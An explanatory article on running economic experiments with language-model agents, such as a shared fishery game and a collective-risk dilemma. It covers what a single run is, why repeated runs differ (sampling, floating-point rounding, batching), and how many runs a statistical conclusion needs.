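# Economic experiments with language-model agents: repeating runs and comparing model families

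## What is an economic experiment with language-model agents, and what counts as one run?

In an economic experiment with language-model agents, researchers place large language models in a situation with rules and payoffs, such as a market, a negotiation or a shared fishing ground, and record how they behave. These models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply. Economists have long run similar experiments on human volunteers. Models are faster and far cheaper, and a researcher can run a small society of them to the end, then restart it from the same point.

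The approach goes back to a 2023 draft by the economist John Horton, who proposed treating language models as simulated economic subjects. In the current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) call such a subject *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. A researcher gives either kind of agent money, information and preferences, then deduces mathematically what *Homo economicus* would do, or runs the language model to see what *Homo silicus* would do.

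Most of Horton's experiments ask one simulated person to make one decision, but in much of the later work, agents interact. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish the same lake for twelve months and can ruin it by taking too much. The example from here on is a slightly smaller version with four agents and twelve rounds.

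### The agent loop

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. In each round, each of the four agents chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to a ceiling of 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. The group can take half the stock each round without shrinking it. For a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 12 per agent in whole tons. If all four take 20, 20 tons remain and the next round opens with 40. If they all ask for 20 again, the lake is empty by the end of round two.

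A language model receives all of this as text. At the start of each round, an ordinary computer program, with no AI in it, writes a prompt for each agent containing the rules, the agent's role, what has happened so far and the current stock. The GovSim prompt gives the model the role of John, a fisherman who shares the lake with four named others and wants a good income over many months. It ends with a question about how many tons John would catch and an instruction to put the final figure after the word "Answer:".

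The model replies with some reasoning and a number. The program looks for the marker, reads the number and treats it as John's action, a step called parsing. The experimenter has to decide beforehand what happens when the reply contains no number, or a refusal. Once the program has a number from every agent, it removes the fish. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, GovSim hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time. The program then reveals the catches, lets the agents talk, doubles the remaining stock, adds all this to each agent's record and writes the next set of prompts.

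An agent's memory is therefore text that the program pastes back into the prompt. "John" consists of a model, a role and a growing record, and the same model can play all four fishermen at once. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the five-agent fishery to test a way of prompting agents to coordinate. In the one month of decisions it prints, each agent calculated a fifth of what the lake could regrow and took 10 tons, though nobody had proposed doing so.

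### Configurations, runs and seeds

A configuration is one complete setting of the experiment. For the fishery, it includes the model, every word of the prompts, the four agents, the twelve rounds, the doubling rule and the settings that control how the model picks its words. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, adds items that are easier to forget, such as the parsing rule and the policy for retrying failed replies. Even a small change creates a different configuration. When Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran GovSim for *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, agents using GPT-3.5 emptied the lake in the first month. When the prompt also warned that the fish would decline if everyone took more than a stated amount, agents using the same model kept the fishery going for all twelve months. Averaging the results of these two configurations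 would make no sense.

The model in a configuration also needs an exact name. A model family, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen, is a line of models that one developer releases under one name. A model version is a single release within a family, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview". "GPT-4" alone is not precise enough, because the developer may change which version the name refers to.

A run is one execution of a configuration, starting with a full lake and ending after round twelve or at collapse. The four agents' catch decisions, up to 48 in total, and all the conversation between them count together as one run.

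Two runs of one configuration can differ because chance enters in several places. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate. The temperature controls how much chance affects which token is chosen. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, while higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Piatti and colleagues set it to zero. A seed is a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same draws each time it is used. In the fishery, it might determine who speaks first, who gets the last fish when the lake runs short, which tokens are chosen, or all of these. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge among agents, uses a single seed to fix the agents' dispositions and opening views, their order, parts of the network that connects them and the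 sampling of every reply. Two papers that each report five seeds may therefore cover quite different amounts of variation.

Finally, a macro outcome is a result that describes the whole group in a run, such as whether the lake survived, how many rounds it lasted, how much fish the group caught, and how unequally the agents shared it. Piatti and colleagues also report a survival rate, the share of runs that last all twelve months. For GPT-4o, the best model they tested, it was 53.3 percent, or eight runs out of fifteen across three scenarios. This rate describes a set of runs, since a single run either lasts all twelve months or doesn't.

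### Why 240 decisions are not 240 observations

Suppose a researcher runs the fishery five times and the lake lasts to the end each time. The data pile up at several levels.

| Level | What it is in the fishery | Number in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A piece of a word in a harvest reply | About 48,000, at 200 per reply |
| Decision | One agent's catch in one round | 240 |
| Round | Four catches and the stock they leave | 60 |
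| Agent | One fisherman's history within a run | 20 |
| Run | One lake from start to finish | 5 |
| Configuration | This model, these prompts, these rules | 1 |
| Model | The version that plays every role | 1 |

Decisions within a run affect one another, so the 240 decisions are not 240 independent observations. If Kate takes 60 tons in the first round of one run, the other three face a depleted lake and have something to complain about in the discussion. They may cut back, retaliate or write a rule, and in each case her first catch affects nearly every later catch in that run. In the next run she may take 12 tons, and the others would not be reacting to a large first catch.

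Statisticians call the mistake pseudoreplication: counting observations that depend on one another as if they were separate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated network, which amount to one experimental unit observed a million times. Its advice is to find the level at which the experiment rolls the dice afresh, and to summarize each unit at that level by one number. In the fishery that level is the run. (The extra decisions are not worthless, but how much they add depends on how strongly they correlate, which takes a calculation of its own.)

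The first round is an exception. The agents choose their first catch privately, before seeing what the others do, so if the model generates each reply separately, the four choices are separate draws from the same configuration. A researcher who only wants to know what this model does with a full lake can count them as four observations. From round two onward, the agents' choices are no longer independent, because each agent's catch affects the lake they all share.

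Interaction may also change the agents in ways unrelated to the task. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They made groups of eight copies of one Qwen model, identical except for a private briefing about how to divide a budget. Some groups then talked in pairs for thirty rounds and others did not. Before and after, every copy filled in a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The copies that had talked shifted about 0.18 rating points more per trait than those that had not, and the difference was nearly the same with a second, unrelated budget problem.

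It is less clear how much of the shift comes from talking to a partner. In a control condition, each copy wrote privately, with no partner, for the same number of calls. This produced about three quarters of the shift, and the remaining difference between talking and writing alone was too small to distinguish from chance. A change in the average answer also doesn't show that agents in one group resemble one another. The firmer reason for counting runs is that agents in a run share a history and affect each other's results, which is the reason Zheng and colleagues give for their own analysis.

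*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes how a property of the model, such as a trained tendency to agree, can shape each agent's behavior, spread as the agents interact, and produce a group pattern that looks plausibly social. If four agents playing fishermen settle on equal shares, a norm may have emerged, or the agents may all be showing the same model's tendency to agree.

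### Learning about people, learning about agents

Researchers run these experiments to learn about people or about the models themselves, and the same transcript can mean different things depending on the purpose. Horton and colleagues want to learn about people, though they consider studying the models' own behaviour worthwhile too. They compare their simulations to economic theory, since both are inexpensive ways to find ideas that then need testing on humans. Vaccaro points to the second purpose. AI agents increasingly negotiate and make purchases on behalf of people and companies, so their behaviour matters whether or not it resembles human behaviour.

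Suppose the four agents empty the lake in round two. The simulation has failed if it was meant to predict what a fishing village would do and real villages manage better. But if the aim was to learn what happens when four such agents manage a common budget or a shared pool of computing power, the collapse is the study's finding. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, similarly distinguishes between a model as "human simulator" and as "evaluation target", and asks for different evidence for each. Only the simulator has to match data from a defined human population.

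That requirement raises the question of whom a model stands for. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues wrote that "any given LLM can act as only a single participant". *AI language models as role-playing tools, not human participants* (Lin, 2024) called this a mistake, since one model can play a teenager or a pensioner depending on the prompt. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) sets out three possibilities. The model might be one representative person who gives the typical answer, a whole population from which each reply is a random draw, or a collection of identities that appear when prompted.

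In support of the population reading, Horton and colleagues note that a model trained on millions of reports of random numbers between 0 and 1 would produce numbers across the whole range rather than keep answering 0.5. In practice, that spread is often missing. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports running 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5. Six could not be analyzed because repeated runs gave the same answer, or nearly the same, to questions on which people disagree. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Liang cites later work on economic games in which a model's replies also varied far less than people's.

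Giving a model different identities in the prompt does vary its answers. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They combined six political outlooks with four price rises and collected 100 replies to each combination. The outlooks moved the answers in the expected directions, but in about half of the 24 combinations all 100 replies were identical, even at a temperature of 1. The 2,400 replies are therefore closer to 24 answers with some noise. According to *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), models also often underrepresent social groups even when the prompt supplies the group's attributes.

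Fifty runs of the fishery are a sample of the runs that this configuration could produce. They support a claim about how often four agents on this version, with these prompts, destroy the lake. That is already useful to someone studying AI agents, but the claim doesn't extend to the next version or another model family. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) makes the same point in another field, noting that researchers can't sample a population of systems from one released model the way a human study draws new participants from a population of brains.

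The fifty runs sample the same thing even if the researcher is studying people. More runs will estimate the model's behaviour more precisely, but they won't change how far that behaviour is from people's. A researcher can widen the sample by drawing four new personas for every run, so that the results also reflect variation in the pool of personas. Human data are still needed to tell whether that pool behaves like the village.

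### Three ways to repeat an experiment

A researcher can try to reproduce a run's transcript exactly by using the same configuration and seed. This checks the software and the records, but a perfect copy adds no information about how often the lake collapses. An exact repeat may also be impossible. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis, can regenerate every task from its seed but offers only partial reproducibility for models' results, because users of a commercial model do not fully control its sampling or infrastructure.

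Researchers draw new runs by keeping the configuration and changing the seed, so that they can measure how the runs differ. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum thirty times with identical parameters but a different seed each time (42 to 71), and used the spread to put confidence intervals on the results.

Rebuilding the experiment independently means writing new software from the published description. This is the most demanding test, and the only one likely to expose an error in the original code. Curvo and colleagues, a separate team, repaired and reused the GovSim code instead of rewriting it, and made three runs per setup where the original had five. Every model that both teams tested had the same pass-or-fail result in the basic fishery. That is decent evidence that the pattern was not due to chance in the first runs,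 but reusing the code would not have exposed a flaw in how it updates the lake.

The usual terms for these activities, "reproducibility" and "replication", are easy to confuse because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose definitions many computer scientists follow, swapped their meanings in 2020. Under the current definitions, in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, a different team reproduces a result by obtaining it with the same setup, and replicates it by obtaining it with independently developed materials. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) finds that repeat studies of commercial models fit neither definition well, partly because the model may have changed since the original study.

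*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes that a repeat succeeds if it yields a similar distribution of results, within margins the researchers set beforehand, such as two standard deviations around the original average. By that standard, a second team has successfully repeated the experiment if its lake collapses about as often as the first team's, even if it collapses in different runs.

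## Why does the same experiment give different results when it is run again?

A researcher can run the four-agent fishery twice with identical prompts and see the fish stock survive once and collapse once. The difference may come from randomness in the sampling of the model's words, the arithmetic used to generate them, the program that simulates the lake, or the service that hosts the model. The researcher can switch off some of these sources and record others, but cannot control a few of them.

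### Choosing the next token

The most obvious source is deliberate: the draw that picks each token. The software divides the model's scores for the candidates by the temperature *T* and turns them into probabilities. With scores *s*, candidate *i* has the probability

exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*).

Say Kate has finished her reasoning and has only the figure left to write. "12" has a score of 24.4, "20" has 24.2, and every other figure scores far lower. At a temperature of 1, she takes 12 tons 55 percent of the time. At 0.5 she takes it 60 percent of the time, and at zero she always does. If all four agents face these odds at a temperature of 1, they all take 12 in about 9 percent of runs.

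### Rounding, and the other requests on the server

Repeated runs often differ even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. Computers store scores with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might calculate the score for "12" by adding 104, 0.4, 0.4 and −80. From left to right, the first two additions both round to 104, and the total is 24.0. If the chip adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 104 and −79.6, which add up to 24.4. The score for "20" is 24.2 either way, so Kate takes 20 tons when the chip adds from left to right and 12 tons when it adds in pairs.

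The order in which numbers are added can depend on other users' requests, because a server processes many requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a batch holds one request, the chip may split each sum between processors to keep them all busy. When it holds four, each processor can take whole sums. In the example, Kate would take 12 tons on a quiet server and 20 on a busy one.

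Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how often repeated runs give different outputs with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The lab asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

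Near-ties like Kate's do occur. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show one in which "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run and trailed it by 46.64 to 46.65 percent in another. They ran four small models on twelve set-ups that differed in the type and number of chips and the batch size. For one reasoning model working on math problems in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the text differed between set-ups on over 90 percent of the problems. In a 32-bit format, it differed on 2.2 percent.

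Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the timing of parallel processors. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees because the usual calculation has no step that depends on which processor finishes first, and an identical batch gives an identical result. That is mostly right, but *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception on one type of chip, where a default software component gave different texts for the same prompt even with a batch size of one. At the 280th token, a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change BF16 can represent at that size, and two candidate tokens swapped rank. Sending one request at a time removes the influence of other requests, but a researcher still has to check that repeated calls match.

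### What exact repetition costs

Calculating in 32 bits makes differences rare, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34 percent less memory than the full 32-bit version and keeps differences below 3.4 percent.

Another remedy is to keep the order of the additions the same for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 short replies rose from 26 seconds to between 42 and 55. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent with its version. On larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that the method more than doubled the waiting time and cut the number of tokens served by up to 74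 percent. The method also slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs exact repetition. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request cut the output of a batch of eleven by 56 percent.

The methods of 2026 keep the fast calculations and control the shape of the batch instead. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and add dummy entries to keep the batch size constant. This serves 15 to 324 percent more tokens than fixing the order of every addition. Qi and colleagues process prompts together but give each one a fixed amount of space. In their tests, this increased waiting time by less than 1 percent compared with ordinary batching. Neither method guarantees the same results if the hardware or software changes. Splitting a model across a different number of chips can also change its output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference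 Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents routines to prevent this.

All of this requires control of the server, which someone who pays for access to Claude or GPT doesn't have. People who control the server can use exact repetition to find bugs, which is one of the uses LMSYS recommends.

### Chance outside the model

Results can also differ between runs because the program that runs the game makes its own random draws. When GovSim shares out scarce fish at random, the agents see the result and react to it. In other games, the draw affects only the payoff. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) had groups pay into a shared pool, with a lottery to decide whether a group that paid too little lost everything. The program used the same ten random numbers in every condition, and all ten were below 0.47. In the games between copies of one model, 96 of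 the 143 groups that missed the target lost everything, while the stated risks implied about 69. The researchers kept the lottery draws from affecting the scores by using each group's expected payoff, the average over all possible draws.

The order of moves matters whenever one agent sees what another has just done. In the fishery, agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, but afterwards they speak one after another in front of the group, and the first speaker may propose a quota that the others accept. A program can fix the order of speakers, which always gives the same agent that advantage, or shuffle it with a seed. Some programs send all the requests at once and post each message as it arrives, so the order depends on network speed and a seed can't reproduce it.

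Failed replies are a less visible source of variation. Asking again samples a new reply, and if the failed replies had something in common, such as a refusal to overfish, retrying removes that behavior from the data. Recording a failure as a catch of zero adds behavior that the model never showed. Huynh and colleagues asked again up to three times, with a new seed, when a reply named no valid amount or ran out of space. This hardly mattered because their format was simple. Only two of 187,000 decisions lacked the required final line, and the program could still read both.

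### Models and data that change between runs

Dated version names help rule out silent changes to a hosted model. Of the five model identifiers that Huynh and colleagues list, three include a date or a dated release number, such as "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001". The other two, "gpt-5.6-luna" and "gemini-3.5-flash-lite", don't, so a later user can't tell from the name alone whether they are getting the same version.

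Services that pass requests on to many developers' models, such as OpenRouter, may also change how they handle those requests. OpenRouter ignored the reasoning-effort setting for recent Claude models until June 22, 2026, when it began to apply it. The same experiment file, requesting high effort, may therefore have tested different configurations on June 21 and June 23. OpenRouter also ignores any temperature a user sets for Claude Opus 4.7, because the model no longer supports the setting. A researcher could request temperature zero, get no error message and wrongly report that the model ran at that temperature.

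Results can also vary when agents read live prices, news or search results. Two runs on different days give the agents different information, so a difference in results may come from the agents or from that information. Researchers can save everything the agents receive and replay it in later runs, but an agent that searches for something new will need a page that nobody saved.

### What a seed fixes

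With an open-weight model, a seed can fix the random draws that select tokens. LMSYS's software accepts a separate seed for each request, so the same scores and seed give the same token at any temperature. But the seed doesn't affect rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that reproducing the numbers the model computes requires separate remedies.

Commercial services offer less assurance that a seed will reproduce a run. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran simulated asset markets with 15 models. They set a new seed for every run, agent and time step on the open-weight models they ran themselves. OpenAI's interface accepted a seed, but its output was described as only "(mostly) deterministic", and Google's did not allow runs to be reproduced with a seed. Fixing the seed could therefore mean three different things within the study.

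A shared seed also can't keep two runs similar once they have diverged. If Kate's catch differs between the runs in round one, every agent reads a different prompt in round two, and the same random number may select a different token. This limits what researchers can gain by comparing two conditions seed by seed.

### Repeating the collective-risk dilemma

Huynh and colleagues tested repetition directly, as part of a study of whether models adjust their cooperation to the stakes. In their game, the collective-risk dilemma, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, then sees what the others paid. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with a probability stated in the prompt.

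If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20 for certain, whereas paying nothing leaves each with 40 and some risk of losing it all. On average, the group does best by paying nothing when the risk is below 50 percent and by paying exactly 120 when it is above. The researchers ran 3,950 games, ten in each condition, nearly all at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows games in which all six players were copies of one model, at eleven levels of risk from zero to certainty.

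| Model | Average paid per player at zero risk | Range of averages at positive risk | Games that reached the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 to 21.6 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.7 to 20.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.0 to 18.9 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 28.6 to 39.9 | 100% | 80% |

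Four of the five models paid about the same whether the risk was 10 percent or 100, and four paid even at zero risk, where a contribution helps nobody. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time at 90 percent risk and never at 10 percent. Qwen's failures came from the last round, when almost all its agents paid nothing after paying 2 units a round for nine rounds. Grok's groups usually reached the target by round seven and kept paying.

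Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly gave the right answer when asked separately which plan earned more, but the answer made little difference to what they paid. At zero risk, telling the agents that only their own cash mattered ended most of Claude's and Gemini's payments and reduced Qwen's. With that instruction, only GPT paid little at low risk and the full share at high risk. The models did little better against partners that followed a fixed script. They played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best total was the equal share they tended to pay anyway.

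In a separate simulation, agents copied whichever model earned more. In a population of six, copying favored Qwen, which paid the least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of thirty, Gemini won at moderate and high risk.

Huynh and colleagues counted the distinct games among the ten in each condition, treating two games as the same only if each of the six players made the same ten moves in both. On average, they found 6.6 distinct games out of ten at a temperature of 0.7, and still found 5.5 at temperature zero. Each request had its own seed, but the seed didn't make the service return identical text. They conclude that rerunning a condition gives a new sample of the same design and can't recreate the old games.

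If anything, 5.5 understates the variation. The count excludes differences in wording that led to the same payment. It also includes Gemini, whose players almost always paid 2 units every round, so the other models' games probably varied more. Games with different records can still have the same outcome. Claude's groups reached the target in all 100 games at positive risk, though only about one player in six paid exactly 2 units every round.

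### How one changed answer grows or disappears

The effect of a small difference depends on the rules and on how the other agents respond. In the fishery, suppose Kate takes 20 tons in round one because of a near-tie, while the other three take 12 each. That leaves 44 tons, which double to 88 by the start of round two. If all four then take 12 tons each per round, the next rounds open with 80, 64 and 32 tons, and the lake is empty by the end of round five. With a total catch of 48 tons per round, a stock of 96 tons holds steady, but any shortfall below that level doubles each round.

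If Kate had taken 14 tons, 50 would have remained and the lake would have been full again by round two. Because the lake holds at most 100 tons, small excesses in the catch don't carry over into later rounds. The agents can also make up for larger excesses by catching less afterward. If all four cut their catch to 10 tons each after Kate's 20, the lake is back to 96 tons a round later and full the round after.

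When a group pays just enough to reach a target, one missed payment can change the result. Five Gemini agents playing with one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually skipped the last payment and the Gemini agents had paid exactly their share. Groups of Claude or Grok agents paid more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target with the same partner.

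In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, markets with the same mix of models sometimes settled near a price of 60 and sometimes produced repeated bubbles. Six agents forecast the price of an asset, and the price is their average forecast plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 70, the price is about 69.5, which is only slightly closer to 60. Agents that see the price rising and forecast a further rise can easily outweigh this small correction.

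*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent condition for opinions. In its model, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own starting view and what it hears from others, with weight λ on the others. A one-time change shrinks each round to at most λ times its previous size, so when λ is 0.25, a shift of 8 points falls to at most 2 and then 0.5. If every round brings a new disturbance of up to δ, the total stays below δ/(1 − λ), which is 1.33δ when λ is 0.25. With no weight on the starting view, λ is 1 and the disturbances can add up for as long as the run lasts. When prompts told agents to hold on to their starting views, the median λ was 0.25. These limits apply to averaged opinions and don't carry over to a lake where the fish double.

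### Why temperature zero is a different condition

Setting the temperature to zero changes how the agents behave and still leaves some variation. Kate's 55 percent chance of taking 12 tons becomes a certainty, apart from rounding. All four agents would then take 12 tons in the first round of every run, compared with about one run in eleven at a temperature of 1. Fifty identical first rounds would not measure how often the group overfishes at the higher temperature.

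Setting the temperature to zero may make little difference to the results. When Huynh and colleagues did this in the collective-risk game, no model's average payment changed by more than about a third of a unit, but they had to run both conditions to find this out. Saxena and colleagues used a temperature of 1 throughout because some GPT models accept no other value.

The variation that remains at temperature zero is also harder to interpret, because it depends on server traffic, hardware and near-ties between candidate tokens, which the researcher did not choose to study. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, with several runs and error bars, wherever the budget allows. A researcher who wants to know how agents behave in use should run them at the temperature they will be used at and measure how much the results vary.

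## How many runs does a conclusion need?

The number of runs needed depends on how much the result varies between runs and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. A few runs are enough if the result hardly varies, but detecting a small difference in a result that varies a lot may take hundreds.

### Comparing two averages

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents on one model cooperate more than agents on another. Each run of the fishery gets a cooperation rate, the percentage of catches that stay within a sustainable share. The standard formula for the number of runs per model is

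*n* = 2(*z*₁₋α/₂ + *z*₁₋β)² σ² / δ².

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, and σ is the between-run standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run falls from its configuration's average. The researcher also chooses α, the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and β, the chance of missing a gap of size δ. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a gap of that size. The two *z* values are the distances on a normal curve that correspond to α and β. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual choices of 5 percent for α and 80 percent for power.

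The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is σ√(2/*n*). At the 5 percent level, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80 percent of experiments to exceed that threshold, the true gap δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 × σ√(2/*n*) in total. Solving for *n* gives about 15.7 × σ²/δ², so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

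Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, derive the same formula and apply it to coding agents. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and scored agents by the percentage they solved. They tested twelve setups, covering every combination of three models, two control programs and two temperatures, and ran each on the full set ten times. The gap between a setup's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

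With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, which matches the paper's table. Raising the power from 80 to 95 percent increases the requirement for a 2-point improvement from 9 runs to 15. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in any of the six comparisons, so it did not lower the number of runs needed.

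Results usually vary much more between runs in economic experiments than in benchmarks. A benchmark score averages 500 separate tasks, so lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel out, whereas one bad start can spoil a whole fishery run. Suppose the cooperation rate has a between-run standard deviation of 20 points, so that runs of one configuration often score anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. Detecting a 10-point gap between two models then takes 15.7 × 20²/10², or about 63 runs per model. A 20-point gap takes 16 runs per model, and a 40-point gap takes 4.

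That last figure is too optimistic because the formula treats σ as known. With four runs per model, the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few results. A *t* test, which allows for this, would detect the 40-point gap only about 65 percent of the time. The same caution applies to the entries in Bjarnason and colleagues' table that call for a single run per agent, because one run gives no estimate of σ and the researcher has to take it from earlier work.

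Pilot runs can provide a rough estimate of σ. If ten pilot runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true value could plausibly be from 14 to 37, so detecting a 10-point gap could take from 30 to about 210 runs. It is safer to plan for a σ higher than the pilot estimate.

Testing several outcomes also raises the number. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), which compares versions of a social simulation, used three measures and divided the 5 percent threshold by three, so that the overall risk of a false alarm stayed at 5 percent. Its weakest effect was about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between matched configurations, and it needed roughly 16 configurations for 80 percent power. In the cooperation example, the same stricter threshold would raise the 63 runs to 84. (Running both models with the same seeds can sometimes reduce the number.)

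### Yes-or-no outcomes

The formula assumes that averages follow a normal curve. That was reasonable for the coding scores, where eleven of Bjarnason and colleagues' twelve setups passed a test for normality, although ten runs are too few for the test to detect modest departures. The assumption is poor for a handful of runs in which the lake either survives or collapses, but exact probabilities are easy to calculate for these.

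If the lake survives in all three runs, its true survival rate could still be low. The exact 95 percent interval extends down to 29 percent, the rate at which three survivals in a row would happen 2.5 percent of the time. After *n* survivals in *n* runs, the lower limit is 0.025 to the power 1/*n*, which is 48 percent for five runs and 69 percent for ten.

A comparison of two models can be equally inconclusive. Suppose the lake survives in all three runs with one model and collapses in all three with the other. If the models didn't differ, all 20 ways of distributing the three survivals among the six runs would be equally likely. In two of them, one model has all three survivals, so the *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the most extreme result possible with three runs per model, so no result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Completely opposite results give a *p*-value of 0.029 with four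 runs per model and 0.008 with five.

| Runs per model | Lowest plausible survival rate if every lake survives | *p*-value if the two models have wholly opposite results | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in a fifth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 0.10 | 51% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.029 | 41% |
| 5 | 48% | 0.008 | 33% |
| 10 | 69% | 0.00001 | 11% |
| 14 | 77% | below 0.00001 | 4% |
| 30 | 88% | below 0.00001 | 0.1% |

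With five runs per model, a single outcome can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. If one model survives all five runs and another survives only one, the *p*-value is 0.048, but if the first model survives four, it is 0.21. Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. Distinguishing a survival rate of 60 percent from one of 50 percent with 80 percent power requires nearly 400 runs per model.

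The last column of the table covers outcomes that a small set of runs can miss. If a configuration produces a market crash in a fifth of its runs, five runs will contain no crash about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the researcher may conclude that the market is stable. A researcher needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash, and 59 runs for the same chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one run in twenty.

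These limits also apply to published results. In the collective-risk games of Huynh and colleagues, Claude succeeded in every game at positive risk, with ten games at each risk level. The ten games at any one level support a success rate of at least 69 percent. All 100 games together support a rate of at least 96 percent if the rate is the same at every level, which is plausible because Claude's payments varied little.

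### Why more agents don't replace more runs

Five runs of ten agents are worth fewer than fifty independent observations. How many fewer depends on ρ, the correlation between agents in the same run. It is 0 when agents who shared a run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 when all agents in a run behave identically. With *m* equally correlated agents per run, the variance of the average is

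1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all the agents were independent.

With five runs of ten agents each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the fifty agents provide about as much information as nine independent observations. Adding agents to each run barely improves this. With 100 agents per run, the five runs are equivalent to just under ten independent observations, and the upper limit is ten, which is the number of runs divided by ρ.

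A researcher who ignores the correlation calculates a standard error that is too small by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. A difference of one true standard error then looks like 2.3 standard errors, and the researcher reports a *p*-value of 0.02 instead of 0.32.

The same problem arises when a study cuts runs into periods. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a market in which agents bid for small jobs or skip a round to train. They designed a prompt that told agents to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. To find out which of the three instructions helped, they had eight versions of the prompt compete in ten markets and measured each version's market share in every ten-round period. They treated the periods as separate samples and found that all three instructions raised market share, with *p*-values below 0.0001.

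Each version's 100 figures come from only ten markets. Agents carry their reputation and skills from one period to the next, so an agent that leads in rounds 31 to 40 will probably do well in rounds 41 to 50. In the worst case, with a correlation of 1 within a market, the 100 figures would hold no more information than ten, and the standard errors would be about three times as large. The effect of self-assessment (4.6 points of market share) would then be roughly 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the effect of planning (2.7 points) roughly 1.3. The real correlation is probably lower, so self-assessment likely did help. The published *p*-value overstates the evidence for planning. Averaging each version's share over the whole market, then comparing the ten averages, would have avoided the problem.

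Even whole runs can depend on one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* reports 468 runs of its opinion experiments, but they use only three seeds and therefore three populations of agents, so it describes its confidence intervals as probably somewhat too narrow.

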